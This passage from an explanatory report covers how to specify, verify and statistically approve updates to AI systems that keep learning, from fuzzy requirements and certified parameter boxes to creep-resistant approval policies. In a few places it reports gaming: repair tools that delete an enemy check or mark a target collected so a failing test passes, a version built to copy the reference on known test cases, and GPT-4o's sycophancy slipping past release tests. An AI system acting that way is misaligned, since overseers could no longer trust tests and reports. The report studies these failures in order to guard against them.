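Whittle and colleagues try the language on a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old widow with high blood pressure. Her fridge should detect as many food packages as possible. Her liquid intake should stay as close as possible to the ideal during the day, but it must reach a minimum before bedtime. This combination of a flexible target and a firm minimum would suit a learning tolerance.

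The flexible part has an exact meaning in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. If the fridge holds ten packages and detects them all, the degree is 1. If it detects eight, the degree is a little below 1, and if it detects none, the degree is 0. The degree measures how nearly a result meets the requirement, whereas a probability measures how likely the result is.

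In this language, the classifier's maker could write that sensitivity SHALL stay at or above 0.90 and that the classifier SHALL raise AS FEW false alarms AS POSSIBLE. The second clause specifies what learning should improve, which a minimum alone does not. The maker would also have to record how the hospital finds out who has pneumonia, which may expose a serious gap in the data. If doctors send unflagged patients home without further tests, many missed cases will never be recorded, and measured sensitivity will be too high.

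A loosened requirement has no clear point at which it is breached, since even a fridge that detects one package in ten meets it to some degree. Whittle and colleagues deliberately leave concrete thresholds to later design work. Their language also has no way to state how probable a breach may be, and they had not yet built tools to detect conflicts between requirements.

### A minimum ability to change

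A system that never learns always stays within its margins, because v_t stays the same as v₀. A learning tolerance therefore cannot ensure that learning achieves anything. For that, engineers also need to require that the system be able to change.

*Planetary Exploration 3.0*, a roadmap by Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026), considers such requirements for spacecraft. Missions to the outer Solar System can take ten years or more to arrive, so engineers cannot easily send a simple probe and then design a better one from what it finds. Surprises are common even at nearer destinations. When the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft reached the asteroid Bennu, the asteroid's surface was much rockier than expected, so the team replaced the planned laser navigation with an experimental method that used images. The roadmap proposes spacecraft designed to make such changes, mainly through software.

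Ono and colleagues describe two ways to write an adaptability requirement. Engineers can list change scenarios, each with a trigger, a current state and a desired result. An invented scenario for the classifier might read: "When a hospital replaces its X-ray machines and sensitivity drops to 0.85, the classifier shall regain 0.90 within 500 confirmed cases of pneumonia." Or they can prescribe design principles, such as spare computing capacity or computers that a team can reprogram in flight. Engineers then verify the requirement by checking that the design follows the principles, that the principles do not conflict, and that evidence links them to adaptability.

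Neither approach guarantees that the system will adapt well. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that scenarios do not cover every unforeseen situation. They assume that a system able to handle a rich enough set of scenarios will probably handle related ones too, but they offer no measurements to support this. A system can also have all the recommended features and still adapt badly.

They also propose a System Adaptivity Level, a whole-number scale that engineers could use in requirements. At level 1, a component might tolerate a stated percentage change in its environment. At level 5, it might pursue qualitatively different objectives, and at level 10 it might serve entirely new purposes. The levels do not yet have exact definitions. A higher level would not necessarily be better. For example, a hospital would not want a pneumonia classifier to take on new purposes without a new approval.

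In their roadmap, Ono and colleagues suggest that slow missions, such as those of planetary rovers, could test some new capabilities during the mission. A flyby is too short for this, so the spacecraft has to behave correctly the first time. Similarly, a promise to restore the reference version within 24 hours of a breach is adequate only if users can bear a day of mistakes.

### Properties that nobody listed

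Any list of protected properties will be incomplete. For example, OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o left out sycophancy. Specifications for fixed systems have gaps too, but an unlisted property of a fixed system stays as it was at approval unless the outside world changes. In a system that keeps learning, the learning itself can damage an unlisted property without breaking any stated limit.

The maker could limit overall change as well as changes in the listed properties, for example by requiring the current and reference versions to give the same answer on at least 95% of X-rays. The maker can check this without knowing the correct answers or listing any properties, but it protects small groups poorly. If two versions disagree on a share d of all cases, they may disagree on as much as d/s of a group that makes up a share s. With d at 5%, a quarter of the answers could change in a group that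 makes up 20% of patients, and every answer could change in a group that makes up 5%.

In the example, 10% of patients have pneumonia. To guarantee that sensitivity falls by no more than two points, the maker would have to set d at 0.2%, which would block almost all learning. A looser limit is still useful for alerting people to inspect the cases where the answers have changed.

Whittle and colleagues answer the objection differently in RELAX. They accept that engineers may be unable to list every alternative behaviour in advance, so their language lets engineers state what the system should achieve and leave open how. This helps when the system meets a known goal in an unforeseen way, but it doesn't address the harder part of the objection, the case where nobody has written down the goal.

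The remaining defence is to limit how long a gap can do damage. Under the classifier's tolerance, approval lapses after 12 months even if every score has stayed above its limits, and people must then review the system again. The maker could also let doctors add a protected property at any time but require a new approval to remove one. With these provisions, a tolerance can make specified losses unlikely, but a system that stays within it may still be unsafe.

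### Room for improvement

A tolerance on a single property can be tight enough to prevent harm without preventing the improvement that learning was meant to bring. A floor on the classifier's sensitivity restricts only losses, so sensitivity may still rise to 1.

The objection is stronger when improving one property worsens another. Suppose an update raises sensitivity from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowers specificity from 0.85 to 0.80. Among the same 10,000 patients, it finds 40 more cases of pneumonia and raises 450 more false alarms. Some doctors would welcome that trade-off, but it violates the specificity floor of 0.82. The maker could permit it in advance by lowering the floor to 0.80 whenever sensitivity is at least 0.95. A regulator could then judge the trade-off before it happens, which is also the idea behind the change plans that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for medical devices.

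Tight margins also slow learning. Because test uncertainty shrinks as 1/√*n*, halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of confirmed cases the maker needs. A small hospital might wait months for enough cases, and its patients would meanwhile depend on an older and possibly worse version.

Online learners may also have to perform worse before they improve. A flight controller that adapts to a damaged wing might fly less smoothly for a few seconds while it collects data. A performance floor that applied at every instant would stop it from learning. Engineers could instead allow a short dip, set a lower floor that the controller must never break, and limit what Tamura and colleagues call settling time, the time a system takes to reach its desired state.

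A tolerance can also become too loose as the system improves. Once the classifier's sensitivity has reached 0.96, a fixed floor of 0.90 would let it fall six percentage points without a breach. Raising the floor after every improvement is risky because measured scores are partly luck. A floor set by the best of many measurements will probably be too high, and sound updates will then fail. It is safer for the maker to raise the floor at a scheduled review, using fresh test cases, and to lower it only with a new approval.

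## Proving which updates are safe

A floor or a margin is useful only if someone can show that an update satisfies it. Testing gives an estimate, but engineers can prove it for some systems. Before learning starts, they can calculate a certified region of parameter values, where a protected property provably holds, and then keep every update inside that region. Alternatively, they can let the system learn freely and prove the property again after each change.

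### An example with two parameters

Suppose a system computes f(x) = wx + b for inputs x from 1 to 2, and the protected property is that the output never falls below 0. Learning can change w and b. The reference version has w = 1 and b = 0.

An engineer chooses a box as the certified region, with w ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 and b from −0.5 to 0.5. Since w is positive throughout the box, the output is lowest at x = 1, where it equals w + b. The smallest value of w + b in the box is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This calculation proves that all of the infinitely many versions in the box are safe.

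Training now produces a version with w = 0.4 and b = 0.2. Its output rises from 0.6 at x = 1 to 1.0 at x = 2, so this version is safe too. But it lies outside the box, so the software replaces it with the nearest version inside, w = 0.5 and b = 0.2, a step engineers call projection. The output now rises from 0.7 to 1.2. If 0.6 and 1.0 were the right answers for the new data, projection has introduced errors of 0.1 and 0.2 without making the system any safer.

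The box is conservative because it covers only part of the safe region, which contains every version with w + b ≥ 0 and 2w + b ≥ 0. No larger box centred on the reference version would be safe, but a slightly smaller one, with w from 0.4 to 1.6 and b from −0.4 to 0.4, is also safe and would have allowed the update. A diamond with corners at (0, 0), (1, −1), (2, 0) and (1, 1) is safe too and would also have allowed it. It has twice the area of the engineer's box because one of its sides runs along the slanted edge of the safe region.

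### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, apply the same idea to neural networks. Let θ stand for all the parameters of the approved model. Let φ(θ, x, y) measure how badly the model does on input x when the correct answer is y, and let δ be the worst acceptable average of φ. A locally invariant domain is a connected set T of parameter values that contains θ and satisfies

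E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

where E is the average over the mix of cases in the original task. In their experiments φ is based on accuracy. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a δ of 0.1 means that every version in T is at least 90% accurate on that task.

A set that contains only θ meets this definition, but it forbids all learning. The researchers therefore look for the largest possible T.

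The definition places no condition on the data from which later versions learn, because projection brings the parameters back into T after any update. A poisoner could push the parameters to the worst point in T, but the average of φ there would still be within δ. Creep cannot take the loss past δ either, because T does not move with each update. If the model learns several tasks in turn, each task has its own region, and the parameters must stay where all the regions overlap.

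### How to find a large box

Nobody can search every possible shape of region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention two simpler families: boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, and zonotopes, which include slanted shapes like the diamond. They develop and test the method only for boxes.

Interval bound propagation checks a box by carrying ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight may lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 and its input is 2, the product lies between 1 and 3. Adding a term between −0.5 and 0.5 gives a range from 0.5 to 3.5. The software repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for the score of each possible answer. If the lowest score for the correct answer is above the highest score for every other answer, every version of the network in the box gets that example right. The calculation takes at most four times as much computation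 as running the network once.

To make the box as large as possible, the researchers use a function with two parts:

L(α, λ) = |T(α)| + λ(δ − φ̄(α))

Here α is the list of limits that define the box, |T(α)| is the size of the box, φ̄(α) is the calculated upper bound on the average of φ over a set of examples, and λ ≥ 0 is a penalty for exceeding δ. The software alternates between adjusting α to increase L and adjusting λ, a method known as primal-dual optimisation. If φ̄ exceeds δ, λ grows until shrinking the box increases L. If φ̄ is below δ, λ falls and the box can expand.

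The search uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer as a stand-in for accuracy, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips and so doesn't show which way to move. After the search, the software separately calculates the box's guaranteed minimum accuracy, so a poor search can produce a small or useless box but not a false guarantee.

The proof covers only the examples used in that calculation. To extend it to other cases from the same task, the researchers subtract a margin for sampling error. For accuracy measured on N independent examples, with a permitted error probability of β, this margin is √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). With 1,000 examples and β = 5%, it is 3.9 percentage points, so a team that wants to guarantee 90% accuracy needs a worst case of 93.9% on its examples. With 10,000 examples, the margin falls to 1.2 points. Strictly, the team should choose the box using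 a separate set of examples, since the search may otherwise fit the box to peculiarities of the examples used in the proof.

### Certified regions in practice

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They split the ten digits into five pairs and trained a small network on one pair after another. In the easiest setting, the network was given the pair each image came from, and all the methods they compared learned new pairs while retaining the old ones. In two harder settings, the network had to tell odd digits from even ones or choose among all the digits seen so far, and average accuracy fell as pairs accumulated. In both, the new method was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee.

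How well the network learned the second pair of digits depended on the choice of box. In the setting with all digits, a network confined to a box chosen only for its size reached just 20% accuracy on the second pair. The researchers then used sample images of the second pair to find the weights that mattered most for learning it. They froze the other 82.5% of the weights and searched for a box in which the important ones could move. Average accuracy on the second pair rose to 73%. Without those images, their best result was 39%, which they got by freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the old pair. Results for these improved boxes varied widely across the 15 runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 points, but the gap between 20% and 73% is large.

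The two-parameter example shows why size is a poor guide. The largest box excluded the update, while a slightly smaller box of a different shape contained it. The researchers also noticed that their search found its most useful boxes early, then kept enlarging them in directions that did not help. They now save boxes during the search and project each update onto the nearest one, or onto the one that gives the best result on the current data. A hospital could collect some images in advance from the X-ray machines it will buy next year and choose a box with room to learn from them, but only if it already knows which machines those will be.

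For larger models, the researchers certified only the last part of the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they trained an 18-layer network on the first task and later retrained only its final layer. To detect hate speech, they trained a single layer on numerical summaries of text from five existing language models, then updated that layer on five other data sets. The guarantees on the original data were often substantial, though sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new data. The language models themselves never changed, so these experiments show only that the method works for a simple classifier attached to a foundation model, although the paper describes it as able to accommodate arbitrarily large foundation models.

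Learning two MNIST tasks with a certified region took 43 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. The researchers attribute most of the extra time to calculating the region, but they report that this step took 13 seconds, slightly less than half of the increase.

### An earlier method with shrinking boxes

The use of boxes goes back at least to *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022). Its method, InterContiNet, trains the network on the first task and then shrinks a box around the resulting weights until the worst version in the box is accurate enough. Training on the next task has to stay inside that box. The software then places a smaller box inside the first one and repeats the process for each later task. The last version therefore lies inside every earlier box, so every earlier guarantee still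 applies to it.

The team chooses how much accuracy to protect. In one experiment with pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% on the first task. A threshold of 95% guaranteed that accuracy on that task would stay at or above 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%, however many tasks followed. A higher threshold would protect more accuracy but leave a smaller box for later learning. Actual accuracy can be far above the guarantee. With a threshold of 5%, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout the experiment.

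Wołczyk and colleagues compared their method with two others that limit forgetting without guarantees. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks, and learning without forgetting (LwF) trains the new version to reproduce the old version's outputs. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, across all five pairs of MNIST digits after the network had learned them in turn.

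| Method | Pair known | Odd or even | Any of ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3 | 64.6 | 19.0 |
| EWC | 97.0 | 76.9 | 18.9 |
| LwF | 97.0 | 82.8 | 49.4 |
| InterContiNet | 98.9 | 77.8 | 40.7 |
| All pairs learned together | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.5 |

With the guarantee, the network lost little accuracy compared with the other two methods. But a limit on forgetting is easier to meet when a network learns little, and in the hardest setting this one averaged 40.7%, against 98.5% for a network that learned all the digits together.

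Wołczyk and colleagues calculated their guarantees on the training data, with no margin for sampling error. They also had to leave out batch normalisation, a common component that rescales signals using running averages, because nobody can predict how those averages will change. In theory, a long enough series of tasks could shrink the box to nothing, though this did not happen in their longest test, which had 20 tasks.

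Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed a method that looks for a large box instead of accepting any adequate one. They found InterContiNet prone to collapse and very sensitive to its settings, and it took 70 seconds in their timing test. They were comparing a rival method with their own, but they point out that the learning rates reported for InterContiNet range from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000, which supports their finding that it is sensitive to its settings.

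### Certified regions for agents that act

In reinforcement learning, a system's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli present CertAlign, which confines a policy's parameters to a region where every policy provably preserves behaviour on the original task. They tested it on two simulated tasks, Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander. They say that, of the methods they tried, only CertAlign preserved the old behaviour both provably and in practice, and that it left the system some ability to learn.

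The same three researchers describe a related method in more detail in *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026). They assume that an engineer can write a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it might lead directly to disaster. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, and the rule marks any move into a hole as unsafe. The software lists every square where at least one move is unsafe. A policy counts as safe if, on every such square, the move it is most likely to make is safe.

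To search for a region, the software needs a smooth measure of safety, so it adds up the probabilities of all the safe moves. If three of the four possible moves are safe and their probabilities add up to more than 3/4, at least one safe move has a probability above 1/4, while the unsafe move has a probability below 1/4. The agent's most likely move must therefore be safe. With M safe moves, the total must exceed M/(M + 1).

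This test is so strict that it cannot certify some safe policies. If the only safe move has a probability of 0.25 and each of four unsafe moves has 0.1875, the agent will make the safe move, but that move's probability is well below the required 1/2.

The researchers trained an agent on one 4 × 4 lake, adapted it to another with holes in different places, and then returned it to the first. These are averages over ten runs on the first lake:

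| Method | Dangerous squares handled safely | Crossings without an unsafe move | Reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Unrestricted training | 88% | 10% | 0.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

All three adapted agents reached the goal on the new lake every time, so in this case staying safe on the old lake did not reduce performance on the new one. On an 8 × 8 lake, SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new task. A few errors can be enough to make an agent fail. The agent trained without restrictions still handled 88% of the dangerous squares safely, but its mistakes were on its usual route.

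The proof guarantees that the agent stays safe on the original task, but not that it keeps performing well there. In a second game, agents collected good apples and avoided poisoned ones. After adaptation, the SafeAdapt agent still made no unsafe choices on the original task, but its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same drop as with unrestricted training. The proof does not cover the new task, so the agent could still fall into a hole while learning on the new lake. The proof also requires the agent to always take its most likely move, because an agent that sometimes picks at random could still pick an unsafe one.

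### Verifying again after each change

Certified regions reject some safe updates because engineers draw the regions before knowing what the system will learn. An engineer who waits for the update can check that version alone. In the two-parameter example, a fresh check would accept w = 0.4 and b = 0.2. But someone has to run the check after every change, and an agent in the field may not have time.

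In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon set out to make these checks fast enough. She named her agents after Isaac Asimov, whose fictional First Law of robotics forbids robots to harm people. The agents follow a plan with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. One example is a planetary mission with two rovers and a lander. The far rover either collects or delivers samples, the second rover receives or delivers, and the lander receives, transmits or pauses.

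Engineers verify such plans by model checking, in which software searches every state the plan can reach and either confirms that a property holds or gives a counterexample. In Gordon's scheme, engineers check the plans before the mission, and an agent repeats the check each time it changes its plan. If the new plan fails, the counterexample helps the agent choose a different change or a repair.

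A change to one agent can affect the others, so the software has to check the combined plan. The two rovers and the lander have only 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combined states, which are easy to check, but ten agents with three states each have 59,049. Gordon uses a 1991 failure in New York to show how one change, in this case made by hand, can affect other systems. As she tells it, AT&T connected its own generators to the local grid to help with a power shortage. An overload then cut off AT&T's power, which brought down its telephone network and disrupted air traffic control across the country.

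Gordon's most useful result is that some kinds of learning need no new check. She proved that certain operators (standard ways of altering a plan) always preserve certain kinds of property. Suppose a change only removes options, so the new plan allows no sequence of actions that the old one didn't. If the old plan never let the far rover deliver while the second rover was busy, the new plan won't either. But the new plan may no longer guarantee that the lander will eventually transmit its data, because the change may have removed the only sequence that led to transmission.

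A team can use such a result to limit the kinds of changes an agent may make. It can then let the agent make any number of permitted changes without approving each one, which no test of individual versions could justify. However, the agent can learn only what those changes can express.

For the remaining operators, Gordon wrote incremental algorithms that check only what the change may have affected. In the best case she measured, one ran half a billion times faster than a full check. That result applies to plans with separate, countable states, and a neural network has no list of such states to search.

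### Reusing proofs about neural networks

Many neural networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive signal unchanged (the unit is "on") and turn a negative one into zero (the unit is "off"). When every unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. A verifier can therefore prove a property by building a tree of cases, splitting on whether a unit is on or off until it can settle each case. With k undecided units there may be as many as 2ᵏ cases, although a good verifier settles most of them in groups.

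After a small update, nearly the same tree will often work. Ugare and colleagues' *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a verifier that starts from a modified version of the old tree instead of an empty one. The verifier also uses the old proof to estimate which splits were useful. The new network must have the same architecture as the old one.

*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes software that goes through the old proof case by case after a network is updated. If the old network had the required property, the software checks whether the argument for each case still holds with the new weights. If the old network had a fault, the software first looks for a fault in the same case. According to the paper, a large change may leave little of the old proof to reuse. The method is therefore better suited to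 frequent small updates than to a complete retraining.

Before reusing an old proof, engineers always need to check that its steps still hold for the updated system. The proof for f(x) = wx + b relied on w being positive, which put the lowest output at x = 1. Suppose an update gives w = −0.1 and b = 0.15. The output at x = 1 is 0.05, which looks fine, but because w is now negative, the lowest output is −0.05, at x = 2. An engineer who reused the old proof without checking that w was still positive would approve an unsafe version.

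Work since then has mostly made the search itself faster. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) still describes incremental verification as an emerging technique, and focuses on the order for examining cases when there is no earlier proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) proposes storing combinations of on and off units that an earlier search ruled out, so that later searches can skip them. This could help a team prove several properties of one frozen version. It is less clear that it would help after an update, because new weights can make possible a combination that the old weights ruled out.

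A team could combine the two approaches by accepting updates inside a certified region immediately and sending any other update to a verifier, keeping the old version in service meanwhile. If the verifier approves the new version, the team can calculate a new region around it. The team has to prove the original property each time so that small losses cannot add up. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues keep examples from old tasks, they similarly recalculate the region around the latest version, which improved accuracy considerably in their harder MNIST settings.

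### When the system repairs itself

Some software changes its own code after a failure, when there may be no time for a full proof. The University of Tulsa's *Embedding Verification Awareness in Self-Repairing Systems* (2019), written for the US Air Force, describes a way to assess a repair before the system applies it. The software keeps a record of how engineers verified each critical requirement. It identifies which parts of that verification a proposed repair affects and estimates the risk that the system will break a requirement. The system can then compare possible repairs.

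This gives an estimate of risk instead of a proof, but it at least directs attention to the requirements that a repair endangers. The researchers also tried GenProg and Darjeeling, two programs that repair code automatically, on a simulated traveller that has to collect targets and watch for enemies. One repair they describe removed the check for enemies, and another simply marked a target as collected. Changes like these can make a failing test pass while defeating the purpose of the program, so a check on a repair has to cover requirements that the failed test did not.

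### Limits of proof

The biggest obstacle is size. Interval bound propagation treats every range as independent of the others, so its ranges become too wide. For example, if a layer subtracts a signal from an identical copy, the result is always 0, but for a signal between 0.5 and 1.5 the method gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors grow from layer to layer. As Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge, the early layers of a deep network may have almost no freedom to change. A more exact method gives tighter ranges but takes longer, and splitting into cases can take exponentially long. None of the experiments described here proved a property of a large language model whose weights were all free to change. For systems of that size, teams have to rely on statistical tests of each update instead. Small controllers with known equations are better candidates for proof, and engineers have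 long sought stability proofs for adaptive flight control.

Someone also has to write the protected property as a formula. That is easy for "the output never falls below 0" and possible for "accuracy is at least 90%", given labelled examples. Sycophancy, which OpenAI's tests missed in GPT-4o, is hard to write as a formula. A team could train a second model to score sycophancy and prove that the score stays low, but the proof would be only as reliable as the scoring model. The proof would also cover only changes to the weights, not changes to an agent's stored memories.

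Finally, a proof holds only for the inputs it covers. The version with w = 0.5 and b = −0.5 is safe for every x from 1 to 2, but at x = 0.5 its output is −0.25. In the experiments with MNIST and Frozen Lake, the researchers knew exactly what the old task was and that it would not change. A hospital has to watch for drift even if its classifier provably never leaves the certified region.

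## Statistical approval of each update

When a team cannot prove that an update is safe, it has to judge the update from a sample of cases. Ordinary statistical tests do this well for a single update. But a system that keeps learning needs many approvals, and a long series of them can go wrong even if each test meets the usual standards.

One cause is luck, because each bad update submitted is another chance for the test to make a mistake. If a test wrongly passes a bad update 5% of the time, a team submits 20 bad updates, and the test results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The probability first exceeds one half at 14 updates.

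The other cause is creep, the build-up of small losses from one approved version to the next. If the maker of the pneumonia classifier lets each update lose 0.01 of sensitivity against its predecessor, sensitivity can fall from 0.92 to 0.82 in ten approvals, even if every test is accurate. The classifier would then miss 180 of every 1,000 patients with pneumonia instead of 80. A fixed floor of 0.90 would block the third update, which would lower sensitivity to 0.89. The maker has to guard against lucky passes separately, because a floor does not prevent them and a stricter test does not prevent creep.

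### Creep in medical software

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each successful drug becomes the comparison for the next, effectiveness can decline from trial to trial, which statisticians call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether the same would happen with medical software that learns, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The risk may be greater for software, because a company can change it much faster than a drug and sometimes has commercial reasons to change a product without improving it.

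They call an update from version f to version f′ acceptable if

m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε for every measure k, and m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one,

where ε is the permitted loss, 0.05 in their simulations. Requiring an improvement somewhere does not prevent creep. An update that lowers sensitivity by 0.025 and raises specificity by 0.0125 is acceptable, and so is a second update that does the reverse. Together they lower both measures by 0.0125.

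Feng and colleagues simulated six approval policies:

- Fixed keeps the first version forever.
- Blind approves everything.
- Reset tests each new version against the one most recently approved.
- Baseline tests each new version against the first one.
- BAC (for "bad approval count") tests each new version against every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- BABR (for "bad approval and benchmark ratios") makes the same comparisons but permits more testing after proven improvements.

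BAC gives each round of testing an allowance, which is the maximum probability that the round passes an unacceptable version. In the simulations, the allowances within a moving window of 15 periods could total at most 0.2. Old allowances become available again as they leave the window. Without a window, the policy would eventually have almost no allowance left and would stop approving even good updates.

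The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version, averaged over 50 runs, in three of the simulations.

| Policy | Updates gradually get worse | Updates improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Updates retrain on more and more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Blind | Omitted, since the classifier becomes useless | 0.711 | 0.958 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.956 |
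| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.958 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.952 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.954 |

Reset allowed creep in the first simulation. After about nine approved updates, sensitivity had fallen from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity by almost as much. Baseline prevented this by comparing every version with the first one. But in the second simulation it let the classifier lose much of what it had gained, because any version about as good as the original could pass. BAC and BABR avoided both problems by comparing each version with all previously approved versions.

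BAC and BABR were slower to approve good updates. When every proposed version was much better than the last, average sensitivity over the run was 0.753 under BAC and 0.757 under BABR, compared with 0.771 under Reset and 0.790 under Blind. The first simulation was also built to cause creep, with each update trading one measure for the other as in the example above. Reset did slightly better than BAC and BABR in the other two simulations, so the case against Reset depends on how likely a developer is to keep submitting slightly worse versions. A company might do so without bad faith, by simplifying its model to save money or repeatedly overfitting it to the training data.

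The guarantees fail when the relative performance of versions changes over time. In one simulation, new versions were worse than the approved one on average but better in certain periods. BAC approved some of them, and the last one approved had a sensitivity of 0.633, while the first version scored 0.773 at that point. Over the whole run the gap was smaller, 0.687 against 0.712. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such methods control errors only if the data distribution stays the same. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could re-examine the software every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

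### Reusing a test set

In these simulations, each version was tested on patient data that arrived after the developer had proposed it. Confirmed diagnoses are slow and expensive to collect, so a team may prefer to reuse the same cases for every version. If 100 versions are all 90% accurate and each is tested on the same 1,000 cases, the best score will be about 92.4% on average, assuming their errors are unrelated. The team will then mistake a chance result for an improvement.

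Statisticians can correct for the number of versions a team tries more easily than for what the developer learns from the results. If a change raises the score by chance and the developer builds the next version on it, that version partly fits the peculiarities of those 1,000 cases. This violates the usual formulas' assumption that a version is independent of the cases used to test it.

The reusable holdout limits what the developer can learn from the holdout, a set of cases that the developer does not train on. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheme in which the developer can analyse the training data freely but can consult the holdout only through an algorithm that checks conclusions against it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved that this prevents overfitting to the holdout even when each question depends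 on earlier answers.

A reusable holdout's protection eventually runs out because it can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), that number grows only with the square of the holdout's size. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) has a matching result for its efficient algorithm, where the number of cases needed grows with the square root of the number of questions. A team therefore needs about ten times as many cases to ask 100 times as many questions.

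Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, restrict the answers as far as possible. Their method, REUSE, tells the developer only which candidate, if any, has replaced the current version. A statistician can then count everything the developer could have learned. With K candidates per round and p replacements in the t − 1 earlier rounds, there are C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds. Every comparison that could arise under any history gets a share of the total error probability α:

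share = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

The shares add up to no more than α. With α at 0.05 and eight candidates per round, a comparison in the first round gets about 0.0016, and one in the tenth round, after two replacements, gets about two billionths. A candidate can still pass with so small a share. The test looks only at cases that exactly one of the two versions gets right, and a candidate that is no better wins each of these with a probability of at most one half. If half of each share goes to this test, a candidate that wins every such case needs 11 wins to pass in the first round and 30 in the tenth.

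In the experiment, a language model spent 200 rounds modifying a program that classifies types of forest, and the researchers repeated this 30 times. With 2,000 test cases, always choosing the candidate with the best score led to 75 replacements, nearly a fifth of the total, that brought no real improvement, while REUSE led to none. But final performance on new cases rose by about seven percentage points with either method, so the false improvements did little lasting harm in this task.

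Dividing α equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons also produced no false improvements, even though it does not account for what the developer learns. It gained only 2.35 points, perhaps because it gives much smaller shares than REUSE to the early rounds, when big improvements are easiest to find. The experiment therefore supports how REUSE allocates its error budget more clearly than it shows that learning from the test set was a serious problem. Sun, Zeng and colleagues also cite evidence that reused benchmarks often cause less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

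### Continual validation, step by step

For some systems, a computer can generate as many new test cases as needed. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, use such cases to approve updates to agents that analyse data and reach a decision, such as whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. The protected property is the Type I error rate, the probability that the agent makes a positive claim when the claim is false. An agent that makes claims more readily has more power, which is the probability that it makes the claim when the claim is true, but it also has a higher error rate. A developer who pursues power alone therefore tends to raise the error rate.

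The method, continual validation, uses two limits. The highest acceptable Type I error rate for any decision is α, and the lifetime risk δ is the highest acceptable probability of ever approving a version whose error rate is too high. (In the formula for a learning tolerance, α stood for the probability of a breach, which is closer to δ here.) For each proposed update, a validator, meaning the software or team in charge of approval, takes these steps:

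1. Freeze the new version, including its model, prompts, tools, code, thresholds and memory.
2. Fix the list of scenarios, each of which describes a situation where the claim is false, and the number of data sets to simulate for each. One scenario might have 36 volunteers, 10% of whom drop out, and two drugs that differ by just enough not to count as equivalent. If the new version uses a new kind of information, add scenarios in which that information varies.
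3. Simulate new data sets for every scenario.
4. Run the new version and a fixed reference analysis on the same data sets, and count the false claims each one makes.
5. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the new version's error rate in each scenario.
6. Deploy the new version if every bound is at or below a validation level α′. Otherwise keep the current version. Either way, tell the developer the result.

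The freeze has to come before the simulation, because a developer who had read the test cases could write a version that copies the reference analysis on them and makes a positive claim on all others. That version would pass whenever the reference analysis would, but its error rate on new data could be 100%. The freeze also rules out online learning, so an agent that learns from its studies has to keep its memory frozen between approvals.

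#### The levels

The validation level is slightly stricter than α, to leave room for a mistaken approval:

α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ)

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.005, this is 0.045/0.995, or 0.0452. A sound version makes a false claim with probability at most 0.0452. The probability that the validator has approved an unsound version, which might be wrong every time, is at most 0.005. The overall probability of a false claim is therefore at most 0.0452 + 0.9548 × 0.005 = 0.05.

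The validator then divides the lifetime risk among all the updates that may ever come. Sun, Zeng and Wang reserve δ₀ = 0.001 for possible errors in what they assume about the reference analysis. That leaves 0.004, of which update number r receives

δ_r = 6 × 0.004/(π²r²)

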